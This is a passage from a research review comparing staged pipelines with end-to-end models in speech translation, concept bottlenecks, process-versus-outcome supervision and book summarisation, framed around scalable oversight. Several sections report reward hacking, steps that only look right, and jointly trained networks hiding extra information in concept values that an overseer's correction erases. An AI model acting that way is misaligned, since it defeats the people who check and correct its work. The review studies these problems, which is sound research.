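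Much besides the parse had changed in those nine years. The new networks were deeper and started from word representations learned from six billion words of text. Still, the pattern of mistakes gives some reason to blame the parser. The network confused one role with another about as often as older systems did, but it missed far fewer roles. He and colleagues suggest that parsing mistakes had made some phrases hard for the older systems to find.

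The network still made mistakes that a good parse would have prevented. In "Sumitomo financed the acquisition from Sears", it attached "from Sears" to "financed" instead of "the acquisition". He et al. found that correct parses could improve the network's results a lot, but that existing parsers made too many errors for it to use their output effectively.

One earlier stage also remained, which was finding the verbs to label. The standard tests provide these verbs, but in ordinary use a program has to find them first. When He and colleagues added a small network to do this, the final score fell by 1.9 points on newspaper text, 3.5 on the Brown sentences and 5.0 on a harder collection. The small network's own F-scores on the three sets were 96.4, 92.4 and 90.7, respectively.

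In 2018, Emma Strubell and colleagues reintroduced syntax as an intermediate training target. They trained one part of a network to point from each word to the word it depends on grammatically, while the whole network learned to label semantic roles. The network beat earlier systems on the standard tests. Used this way, a parse can inform the labeller without limiting in advance which phrases it can label.

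The benefit of adding syntax seems to have shrunk since. *Syntax Role for Neural Semantic Role Labeling* (2020) compared several ways of adding it and concluded that the improvement was gradually reaching its limit now that role labellers start from pre-trained language models. Hard pruning, an older technique in which a program uses the parse to rule out candidate words, was poorly suited to deep networks. That fits the rest of this history, since the labeller cannot recover a word that was ruled out because of a parser's mistake.

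### Tasks on which separate stages won

In some other language tasks, unlike in role labelling, separately trained steps still beat direct or jointly trained systems after neural networks improved. One such task is extracting facts from text, where a system finds the names in a sentence and then the relations between them, such as who works for which company. In 2021 Zexuan Zhong and Danqi Chen trained a separate network for each step and beat the joint models of the time, which many researchers had expected to do best because each step gives clues about the other. Their relation network reads the original sentence, with markers around the names that the first network found.

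Thiago Castro Ferreira and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2019 for programs that turn database records into prose. Their pipeline ordered the facts, divided them among sentences and then chose the wording. It produced better texts than end-to-end systems and coped better with subjects that were not in the training data.

*Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and Sun, 2026) compares the two designs using the same data and the same starting model. The task is to decide whether a tweet is offensive, then whether the offence has a target, and then whether the target is an individual, a group or something else. The cascade uses a separate network for each question, while the joint model answers all three with one shared network. The cascade was more accurate on every question. Its largest gain was 7.1 points, on the question with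 the most imbalanced training data, where 88% of the examples had the same answer. However, the cascade took 1.67 times as long to run and had three times as many parameters, so some of its advantage may come from its size.

The per-question scores use only tweets for which the question arises, so the comparison leaves out mistakes inherited from earlier networks. When Ren and colleagues ran the cascade from start to finish, about a fifth of the errors came from the network that decides whether a tweet is offensive. Later networks could not correct these errors, even though every network reads the original tweet, because those networks don't run once the cascade has classed an offensive tweet as harmless. The same problem would arise with an AI system that filters which pieces of work an overseer sees.

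### Speech translation and the supply of data

Speech translation is probably where the two designs have been compared the longest. A cascade runs a speech recogniser and then a translation model, while a direct model produces the translated text directly from the sound. By 2019, some published comparisons favoured cascades and others favoured direct models. Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation*, suspected that the amount of training data explained the disagreement.

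They trained both kinds of system on Spanish telephone conversations with transcripts and English translations, then repeated the comparison with smaller portions of the data. The BLEU scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how closely each system's wording matches human translations.

| Training sentences | Cascade | Direct model |
|---|---|---|
| 139,000 | 32.5 | 35.3 |
| 69,000 | 26.5 | 24.7 |
| 35,000 | 16.8 | 14.9 |
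| 14,000 | 6.6 | 6.1 |

The direct model did better only with the full data. Sperber and colleagues' explanation is that going directly from Spanish speech to English text is harder to learn than either transcription or translation alone.

Even this comparison favors the direct model, because the two systems rarely have equal data. The largest collections of translated recordings at the time held about 200 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for transcribed recordings, and translated text was even more plentiful. A cascade can train separately on transcribed recordings and translated text. When Sperber and colleagues gave the direct model 35,000 translated recordings plus all the transcripts and text translations, it scored 23.4. The cascade, which needs no translated recordings, scored 32.5 with the same transcripts and text. When the direct model had its full set of translated recordings,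 adding 61 million sentences of film subtitles raised its score by 3.2% and the cascade's by 6.2%, but the direct model stayed ahead.

Scalable oversight has a similar imbalance because judgements of whole tasks, such as summarising an entire book, are scarce, just as translated recordings are.

Sperber and colleagues also ran an oracle test. With correct transcripts, the cascade's score rose from 32.5 to 58.2, so the recogniser's mistakes had lowered it by almost 26 points. A direct model, which has no intermediate transcript, recovered less than three of those points with the full data. An oracle test measures the gain from repairing a stage, which can be a very poor guide to the gain from removing it. Here, the casual speech and poor sound that caused the recogniser's mistakes were still in the recordings, and the direct model had to deal with them too.

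*When End-to-End is Overkill* (Min, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a remedy similar to that of Finkel and colleagues to speech translation. A speech recogniser usually keeps several candidate transcripts but passes on only the one it ranks highest. Among the top five, the highest-ranked transcript led to the best translation only 45% of the time. In one case the recogniser had written "rays" where the speaker said "race", and a lower-ranked candidate had the right word. Min and colleagues gave the translation model all five candidates, but this raised the BLEU score by just 0.1 before they lined up the matching words. Once they had lined up the words and added a coded version of the sound itself, the cascade, which had scored 36.8 in its plain form, became comparable to a direct model that scored 38.0.

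### Stronger components on both sides

Large language models have since changed both designs. Developers can use them for the translation stage of a cascade or connect them to an audio encoder, which produces a direct system called a speech language model. Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs*, tested 22 systems on a suite called Hearing to Translate, which covers 16 benchmarks, 13 language pairs and nine conditions, such as background noise, strong accents and long recordings. Twelve of the systems were cascades, six were speech language models and four were direct models without a large language model. All had fewer than 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

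Cascades were the most reliable overall. Most of the speech language models were clearly worse, but the best two, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, matched or beat the leading cascades on several benchmarks. Direct models without a large language model usually did worst. Human raters scored a sample of translations, giving the chosen cascade an average of 81.7 out of 100, the speech language model 80.4 and the older direct model 78.3. The cascade came first in five of eight language directions. Because each direction had only 60 items, I would treat the gap between the top two as weak evidence that the cascade is better.

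The quality of the components explains much of this. OWSM, the weakest direct model, scored 51.7 on the FLEURS benchmark when it translated English speech by itself. When OWSM only transcribed the speech and the language model Aya translated the transcripts, the score was 91.8. OWSM evidently recognised speech well enough but translated poorly. In a cascade, an engineer can replace the weak component and keep the good one.

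For the same reason, when cascades win, it may only be because they contain better language models. Papi and colleagues tested this by building cascades around Qwen3, the language model that also underlies the direct system Qwen3-Omni. The direct system beat the best of these cascades on five of seven scores and lost on the other two. All the differences were below 1.5 points, and the researchers take two points as the difference at which people agree with the metric about 90% of the time. With the same language model, the direct design therefore had only a slight advantage, and it needed extra training, whereas the cascades used existing parts.

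Which system performs better can also depend on the metric. In *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation*, Luu and Bojar (2025) compared a direct system, which connected part of the speech recogniser Whisper to the language model Gemma 2, with a cascade of Whisper and the translation model NLLB. On COMET, which uses a trained model to estimate translation quality, the direct system scored higher on all four English–German test sets, by 1.2 to 6.0 points. On BLEU, it scored higher on two and lower on the other two. Luu and Bojar nevertheless concluded that cascades remained the state of the art, partly because every entry in one track of a 2024 speech translation competition had been a cascade.

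In *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task*, Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà and colleagues (2026) again chose a cascade for that year's edition of the competition, citing the previous year's results and the freedom to pick each component. In preliminary tests, they kept their old recogniser and tried newer translation models. The best of these raised a trained quality metric for English to German from 86.9 to 91.1, although a simpler measure of matching characters fell slightly. They also added knowledge at the transcript stage by extracting key terms from the paper being presented and making the recogniser more likely to write them, which cut its word error rate from 7.2% to 6.4%.

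Results are just as mixed for translation into speech, where cascades usually add a third stage to read the translation aloud. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 1,248 combinations of system and language and found no design that was consistently best. In a test with medical conversations in English and Chinese, native speakers preferred a three-stage cascade 70% of the time and the best direct system 17% of the time. But the same type of cascade did badly from English into Hindi and Korean, where its speech synthesis had less training data. Koudounas and colleagues conclude that the weakest component for a given language limits the whole cascade.

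### Noise and tone of voice

Cascading errors are easiest to see in noisy recordings. In Papi and colleagues' tests, every system did worse when there were other voices in the background, but five of the six speech language models held up at least as well as the cascades. The researchers inspected the outputs and found that recognisers often invented text when the sound was unclear. The translation model had no access to the recording, so it translated the invented text and sometimes made the errors worse. The best direct system also did well on speech that switches between languages, though cascades with a good recogniser came close.

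Papi and colleagues found that cascades were more robust on emotional speech than all the direct systems except Qwen3-Omni, even though a transcript of "that's just great" is the same whether the speaker is pleased or furious. Earlier research had found direct systems better at using tone of voice. One possible reason for the different result is that the direct models had access to the tone but had not learned to use it. Another is that the scores come from metrics for written translations, so a translation that misses the speaker's anger may lose few points if its words are otherwise accurate.

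In speech-to-speech translation, Koudounas and colleagues found that the best and worst systems differed by more than 30% in naturalness and in how well they preserved the speaker's voice, but by only a few points in translation quality. Direct systems sounded more natural, while cascades were surprisingly better at preserving the speaker's voice and timing because of their specialised speech synthesis. Plain text doesn't record how a voice sounds, so the final stage must be getting that from the original recording.

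### If somebody had checked the transcripts

Every stage in these comparisons ran without supervision, like the unchecked pipeline in the example above. This is the least favourable condition for working in steps.

Oracle tests come closest to adding an overseer, because they show what a perfect one could achieve. If someone had corrected every transcript in Sperber and colleagues' experiment, the cascade would have gone from three points behind the direct model to 23 points ahead. If the benefit grew in proportion to the corrections, an overseer would have needed to make only about 11% of them for the cascade to match the direct model. With real checkers the benefit would not be proportional, since the mistakes they miss may be the ones that harm the translation most. The correct transcripts also came from people who had transcribed the calls themselves, and an overseer who did that would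 be replacing the recogniser rather than supervising it.

Many people can check a transcript. Someone who speaks only Spanish can compare a Spanish transcript with the recording, while checking a direct model's English translation against that recording takes someone who understands both languages. The cascade still needs a bilingual person to check its second stage, but that person can work from text. Parses are much harder to check because few people without training in grammar could tell a wrong tree from a right one, so a parsing step may help the system without helping the people who oversee it.

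Correcting a step also helps only if later stages depend on it. Sperber and colleagues built a model in which the recogniser still writes a transcript, but the translation stage receives a summary of the sound the recogniser was using at each point instead of the words. Random errors in 10% of the transcript lowered this model's score from 35.3 to 32.0 and the ordinary cascade's from 32.5 to 25.7. However, correct transcripts raised the model's score by only five points, compared with almost 26 for the cascade. Because the model's translation stage relied less on the transcript, both errors and corrections had less effect on the translation.

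A variant that also passed on some of the recogniser's information about the words scored 36.7 by itself and 58.3 with correct transcripts, beating the cascade in both conditions. It was also more sensitive to added errors than the version without that information. A system can therefore be both accurate and open to correction, but one that responds strongly to an overseer's corrections will probably respond strongly to mistakes in the same place.

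A transcript can also be a poor indicator of translation quality when one model produces both. On one of Luu and Bojar's test sets, the direct model's transcripts had a word error rate of 22.6%, against 11.8% for Whisper's. The direct model's translations still scored five points higher than the cascade's on COMET, though about two points lower on BLEU. Someone comparing only the transcripts would have chosen the cascade with some confidence, even though the two translation metrics disagreed about which system was better.

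A checker would be most useful when the audio is noisy, but checking is also hardest then, because catching a fluent but invented sentence means going back to a recording in which the words are difficult to make out. None of these experiments measured how often people would catch such sentences.

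## Training experiments with supervised intermediate steps

Most comparisons of speech and language systems changed the components or the data along with the number of stages. A cleaner test keeps the task and data fixed and changes only how developers supervise the steps during training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues ran such a test on two image tasks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The first task was grading knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten features such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. The second was recognising 200 bird species in photographs, using 112 features such as wing colour and beak shape.

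### Networks that predict named features first

A concept bottleneck model predicts features of this kind, called concepts, from the image and then predicts the answer from the concepts alone. It is a strict pipeline inside one network, and Koh and colleagues trained it in three ways. In independent training, the part that gives the answer learns from the true concepts, although in use it will receive predicted ones. In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the answering part then learns from its predictions, mistakes included. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

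error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts,

where a larger λ puts more weight on the concepts. The table compares these models with direct networks. The X-ray column gives the root-mean-square error in grades.

| Training | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Direct, answers only | 0.441 | 17.5% |
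| Direct, with concepts as an extra training target | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy, and a sequentially trained model did about as well with a quarter of the data as the direct network did with all of it. The task suits the method, since radiologists use these features to assign the grade. On the birds, every bottleneck model did worse than direct training. The most accurate network there learned to predict the concepts but didn't have to base its answer on them. The concept labels were evidently useful, and the bottleneck lowered accuracy.

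Koh and colleagues also analysed a simplified case in which every relationship is linear and the answer depends on the input only through the concepts. With d input values, k concepts, and noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the answers, they showed that for large training sets

(excess error with an independent bottleneck) / (excess error of direct training) ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

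Excess error is the error beyond what the best possible predictor would make. If there are ten concepts and 1,000 input values, and the concepts are a tenth as noisy as the answers, the bottleneck system has at most 10% of the direct system's excess error. If the concepts are instead ten times noisier than the answers, the bound rises to 91%, which guarantees little advantage.

### Correcting a concept by hand

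A radiologist who sees that the network has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that value, and the network then recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with true ones. Two corrections per X-ray reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten concepts corrected, the independently trained model was the most accurate, although it had done slightly worse than the other two without corrections. The part of it that predicts the grade had learned from true concepts, so corrected inputs resembled its training data.

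Replacing predicted concepts with the true ones can also do harm. It slightly increased the error of one jointly trained model with a very small λ. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) gives a likely reason. When researchers allowed a jointly trained network only a single concept, it still passed on information about the answer that the concept did not contain. A predicted concept is a number, and a network can use the difference between 0.71 and 0.74 to encode information unrelated to bone spurs. An overseer who replaces the number with the correct value also deletes that information.

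According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), sequential training is a compromise. The answering part adapts to imperfect concepts during training. The concept predictor never trains on the answers, so its training doesn't reward hiding extra information in its output.

Koh and colleagues also found that a bottleneck can make a model more robust. They pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The direct network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. A concept such as a black wing occurs in many species, and therefore against many backgrounds, so the concept predictor could rely less on the background. The researchers caution that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes between training and use.

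### Training models to answer subquestions

Koh and colleagues had correct labels for every concept. In *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2023) studied question answering with human-written subquestions but did not have correct answers to the subquestions. The main questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from Wikipedia passages, and DROP, which requires operations such as counting and comparing. They fine-tuned (further trained) five existing language models on these questions, with and without the subquestions.

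In the explicit settings, the model answered one subquestion at a time and inserted each answer into later subquestions. The implicit settings kept the original question and put markers before it for the kinds of reasoning needed, such as "select" or "intersection". The table shows the percentage of HotpotQA questions for which Alpaca and LLaMA, the two largest models at seven billion parameters each, gave exactly the expected answer.

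| Training setting | Alpaca | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| No decomposition | 59.9 | 59.8 |
| Explicit | 54.8 | 53.4 |
| Explicit, with earlier subquestions in view | 53.8 | 57.7 |
| Explicit, with all subquestions and predicted answers in view | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| Implicit | 57.0 | 60.9 |
| Implicit, markers in random order | 58.3 | 50.9 |
| Implicit, repeated markers kept | 58.5 | 53.7 |
| Explicit and implicit combined | 55.0 | 59.3 |

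Only one score is higher than that of direct training, and the difference is within the variation between training runs. For the three smaller models, most settings matched direct training on both datasets, but the plain explicit setting and the combined one fell below it. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the training signal reaching only the last subquestion in those two settings. The model's earlier answers are plain text by then, so it cannot learn from a wrong final answer which earlier answer to change.

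Decomposition helped when training data was scarce. A model that answered the subquestions in turn, with no training on HotpotQA, beat a directly trained model until that model had between 100 and 250 examples. With a different base model, the directly trained version overtook it between 250 and 1,000 examples. In speech translation, cascades, which transcribe speech and then translate the transcript, had a similar advantage with small datasets.

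Wei and colleagues also examined 50 wrong answers from the untrained step-by-step system. In 21 cases the dataset was at fault, often because it did not list the model's wording as acceptable. Of the other 29 errors, 20 were cascading errors and nine arose at the last step. In one cascading error, the question was whether Deerhunter and Nine Lashes are both American Christian rock bands. The model wrongly answered yes for Deerhunter. It then correctly combined that answer with its yes for Nine Lashes, so its final answer was wrong.

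The study is good evidence that decomposition alone adds little once a model has a few hundred examples. It is much weaker evidence about supervising the steps, because nobody corrected the intermediate answers or trained the models on correct ones, as the theorems about learning from intermediate answers require.

### Feedback on reasoning in school mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, directly compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. For outcome supervision, they had the model write many solutions, trained it on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people.

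The researchers also trained reward models, which score another model's work. The outcome reward model was trained on whether solutions reached the right answer, and the process reward model was trained on human judgements of each step. At test time, the language model generated 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model. In the table, "flawed reasoning" is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

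| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The kind of supervision hardly affected final accuracy, but it did affect the quality of the reasoning. With voting, models trained only on answers reached the right answer through flawed reasoning on about 15% of all problems, compared with about 9% for models trained on human solutions. One solution to a problem about face masks assumed there were "2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total.

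The outcome reward model's scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they trained a language model to score well with such a reward model, instead of training it directly on right answers, flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may hold only in mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other tasks, such as earning high user ratings, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome.

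Better reasoning also made it easier to tell which answers to trust. When the system declined the 30% of problems with the lowest reward-model scores, the error rate on the rest fell about fivefold for models trained on human solutions (in the best case, from 14.1% to 2.7%) and about threefold for the model trained on answers only.

### A larger test with competition problems

About six months later, OpenAI researchers found a clear advantage in accuracy as well. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems. They trained a process reward model to estimate the probability that each step was right, then multiplied the estimates to score a whole solution. As in a pipeline of independent stages, this multiplication penalises length. Twenty steps at 99% each score 82%,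 while five steps at 97% each score 86%.

Using the process reward model to choose among many solutions to each problem, the system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than with an outcome reward model or a majority vote. The lead grew with the number of candidate solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model reached 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and voting 61.3%. Lightman and colleagues did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the results concern picking good solutions rather than learning to produce them.

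The two large reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, which made the comparison uneven. The researchers therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Outcome labels worked better when the large model marked a solution wrong for any mistake than when a program checked only the final answer. Some of the apparent weakness of outcome supervision therefore comes from answer checks that accept bad reasoning when the final answer is right.

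Lightman and colleagues think the amount of feedback explains why Uesato and colleagues found no such gap in accuracy between process and outcome supervision. In Lightman and colleagues' results, a little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision moves ahead as the number of step labels grows. Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels.

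For scalable oversight, the more important limitation is that the labellers had help. Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers the correct final answer to each problem, and Uesato and colleagues showed theirs a complete reference solution. People overseeing tasks that are too hard to judge as a whole would have neither.

### How people and programs label steps

Labellers in both studies labelled the steps of a solution only up to the first serious mistake. Later steps are hard to label because, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes, it can be unclear what "correct" means after a mistake. For example, a step may follow logically from the previous one but rely on a wrong number.

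People disagree even about simple problems. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their training labels, either because the annotator often disagreed with others or because the problem was ambiguous. In the evaluation, the model trained on human solutions, with voting, had a flawed-reasoning rate of 4.8% if both raters had to agree on a mistake and 18.0% if one was enough. For the model trained only on right answers, the rates were 7.9% and 31.7%. These ranges overlap, so the difference between the averages, 11.4% and 19.8%, is less certain than it appears. Lightman and colleagues accepted only labellers who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time in a screening test, and kept testing them afterwards.

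Step labels from people are slow and expensive, so most developers have looked for automatic methods. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes two. In Monte Carlo estimation, a program measures how often completions of a partial solution reach the known answer, as in Jia and colleagues' method for deriving step feedback from outcomes. Tree search builds on this idea by exploring many branching continuations, which gives more stable labels for long solutions. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) writes the quantity behind such labels as

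q_t = P(final answer correct | problem and steps 1 to t).

The score is noisy because it is based on only a few attempts. Suppose a correct step leaves a hard problem half finished and the model completes it 10% of the time. With eight attempts, there is a 43% chance that all of them fail and the step looks worthless. More attempts would reduce this noise, but q_t would still measure the chance of success rather than whether the step is correct. A mistake that the model later corrects 60% of the time gets a much higher score than the correct step on the hard problem. The score also depends on which model completes the solution.

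Researchers use the term "process reward model" both for models that predict whether a step is correct and for models that predict eventual success. The difference matters for oversight because a person checking an argument needs to know about an error even if the model usually recovers from it. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) used ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, to evaluate a reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels. The model's F-score was 35.2 on school problems and 17.9 on olympiad problems. Labels based on how far each step moves a model towards the correct answer gave better results, but somebody must still know that answer.

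### Why DeepSeek trained R1 without step rewards

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) first describes a version called R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many responses and training favours those with high rewards. Simple rules set the rewards by checking the response's format and either checking its final answer or running the program the model had written. With this outcome supervision, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

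R1-Zero also solved 95.9% of the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had used, with one attempt per problem and no reward model to select solutions. The comparison is not controlled, because DeepSeek started from a newer model and used a great deal of computation. But the result shows that step rewards were unnecessary for high accuracy on tasks with checkable answers.

DeepSeek tried process reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them. Its developers found it hard to define a small step in general reasoning. They also found it hard to tell whether a step was right, since automatic labels could be unsatisfactory and human labelling did not scale. Finally, they said that training against a learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task better. Retraining the reward model to prevent this, they added,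 takes more resources. This last objection also applies to learned outcome reward models, and DeepSeek avoided both kinds for reasoning tasks.

DeepSeek still considered process reward models good at ranking finished solutions or guiding a search. This agrees with Lightman and colleagues' results, which came from ranking. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained can learn to exploit any weakness in the reward model. Ranking alone avoids this problem because the solutions are written without regard to those weaknesses.

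R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages, typically English and Chinese. When developing R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier for people to follow and check.

### Step rewards since R1

Much of the more recent work on step rewards tries to reduce the need for separate step labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, still describes reliable step labels as the central challenge. One method it covers, PRIME, derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on new attempts by the model being trained. Another, for programming, rewards good reasoning only when the final program is correct, so that polished reasoning cannot make up for a failed program.

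Researchers are also trying step rewards outside mathematics. *FaithMed* (2026) describes a system for medical questions in which a judge scores each step against written criteria. The criteria for a search step cover how the model acquires evidence, and those for a step taken after reading search results cover how it appraises and applies the results. Training then favours steps that score better than alternatives taken in a similar situation. This method doesn't require knowing whether every step is true, but the reward depends on the criteria and on how well the judge applies them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that rewarding steps can teach a model to write steps that only look right.

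### Learning to summarise books from judgements of short texts

A novel has no single correct summary to check a model's final answer against, so Wu and colleagues trained their book summariser on people's judgements of the subtasks. Labellers first wrote summaries for GPT-3, an early large language model, to imitate. They then chose between pairs of the model's summaries, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the summariser to write summaries that the reward model rated more highly.

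The researchers trained the model on each summary in the tree as a separate task, without rewarding or penalizing a summary for its effect on the summaries above it. If a passage summary left out a detail that only became important ten chapters later, the training signal did not reflect that later consequence. The researchers gave the model some context by including earlier summaries from the same level with each new text.

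Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, after its training data ended. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the others from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like a list of events.

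Raters scored whole-book summaries significantly lower than any of the individual steps, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating at each level. The lower scores also reflect mistakes that only someone who had read the book could notice, such as the supposed marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*.

In another test, a separate model used the summaries to answer questions about books and film scripts. It scored 21.0 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers when given the summaries one level below the top, and 18.5 when given the final summary. The lower-level summaries are longer, so the last round of compression may have removed useful details.

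More training on the original passages generally improved the ratings of summaries one level up, so better early steps helped later ones. But training on the full tree gave disappointing results, similar to those from training on only the first subtree (the first group of passages in a book and the task of combining their summaries). The last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

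One possible reason is that the higher levels take the model's own summaries as input, and each round of training changes those summaries. The model then has to combine summaries unlike those it trained on, much as an independently trained concept model learns from true concepts but then receives predicted ones. Wu and colleagues did not measure how much this mattered. They also did not train a direct system on whole books, because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. The falling ratings show that errors accumulated in the tree, but they do not show whether a direct system would have made fewer errors.

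### Training on parts and training on whole tasks

If people can judge only parts of a task, training has to rely on those parts, and the model must then combine what it has learned. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small programming exercises. A part might be inserting the number 4 into a list, and a whole task might be applying six insertions and deletions in a row and giving the final list. One copy of a model was trained on parts and another on whole tasks, for the same number of training steps. Both were rewarded only for a correct final result.

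Models trained on the parts of a task got better at those parts but often improved little or not at all on the whole task. Training on whole tasks improved whole-task performance and usually preserved or improved performance on the parts. This pattern held for three models from different developers and was strongest when a task split into branches that the model later had to merge. On these branching tasks, the model was nearly perfect at the separate skills before either kind of training. Yet as problems got longer, the whole-task performance of the copy trained on parts fell quickly to almost zero. The copy trained on whole tasks did much better, though its performance also declined sharply.

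A whole task contains several operations, so the second copy got more practice from the same number of training steps. But lack of practice on the parts cannot explain the result for branching tasks, because every copy had already nearly mastered those parts.

He and colleagues explain the difference with a bound. If ε is the error rate on parts as they appear in training, then under their assumptions

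P(whole task fails) ≤ C × ε.

The factor C measures how well the training examples cover the situations that arise during a whole task. At best it equals the number of steps, so a 1% error rate over 20 steps allows up to a 20% failure rate. If some situation is ten times rarer in training than in whole tasks, C can be ten times larger, which would raise that limit to 200% and make it useless. Some situations, such as having two branches ready to continue, never occur when a model practises one part at a time. In that case, even perfect accuracy on the parts doesn't guarantee success on whole tasks. A mistake in the first step normally ruins the whole task, so a model that rarely fails whole tasks must do well on first steps.

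The researchers also trained a model to imitate correct worked solutions that showed the state after every operation. The model did well on problems of familiar length, but supervising every step did not prevent it from doing much worse on longer ones. Reinforcement learning on final results held up better on the longer problems.

A small pilot with software tools showed the same pattern. With 300 training examples in each condition, training on requests that needed one tool call transferred poorly to requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several worked for both. The results pose a difficulty for scalable oversight, since He and colleagues could train on whole tasks only because a program could check the final answers.

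Wu and colleagues' work suggests a partial solution. Their first subtree included one task of combining summaries, and what the model learned from it carried over to the rest of the book. A person may be able to judge a small version of the whole task even when the full-sized one is too large to judge, which would give the model some practice at recombination. Skills also carried over from short tasks to longer ones in the models studied by He and colleagues, but with falling accuracy.

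In preliminary tests, He and colleagues found that the model's final accuracy consistently fell when it had to report intermediate states in a form that a program could check. They suggest that the fixed format interfered with the model's tendency to go back and correct itself.

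## Experiments on language models that work in steps

Researchers can also study intermediate steps in a trained model by changing only how it has to answer. The research group EleutherAI did this with GPT-3, which struggled even with simple arithmetic. GPT-3 had to evaluate expressions such as (3 + (7 − 2) × 4) × 2, which varied in how many layers of brackets they had. In the direct condition, the prompt included ten examples that showed only problems and their results. In the stepwise condition, the examples also showed the expression after each simplification, and GPT-3 had to write out its own simplifications in the same format.

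GPT-3 gave the right result 66%, 39% and 17% of the time at depths of one, two and three when it worked in steps, compared with 15%, 4% and 2% when it answered directly. Steps helped at every depth, but accuracy fell faster than the multiplication model predicts. If each extra layer had reduced accuracy by the same proportion, it would have been 44% at depth two and 29% at depth three. Deeper expressions made each step harder because GPT-3 had to copy out everything it had not yet simplified. The share of stepwise answers with a broken format, usually unbalanced brackets, rose from 4.5% at depth one to 46% at depth three.

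A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so the stepwise answers might have been more accurate only because their extra tokens gave GPT-3 more computation. EleutherAI tested this by padding the direct prompts with blank tokens to the same length. The padding lowered accuracy, so GPT-3 needed the intermediate results and not just more computation.

In a harder test, GPT-3 had to evaluate a series of functions, each built from several copies of the one before. One call to GPT-3 listed the values needed, further calls worked them out, and a last call combined them. This raised accuracy from 2.8% to 22% at the lowest depth, but accuracy at the third depth was only 0.9%. On MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers, steps made almost no difference, and accuracy stayed between 20.8% and 22.5%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. EleutherAI attributes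 this to the worked solutions, which often left out the hard part, such as recognising that distance is speed multiplied by time, so GPT-3 still had to do that part in a single step.

### What isolating subquestions costs and gains

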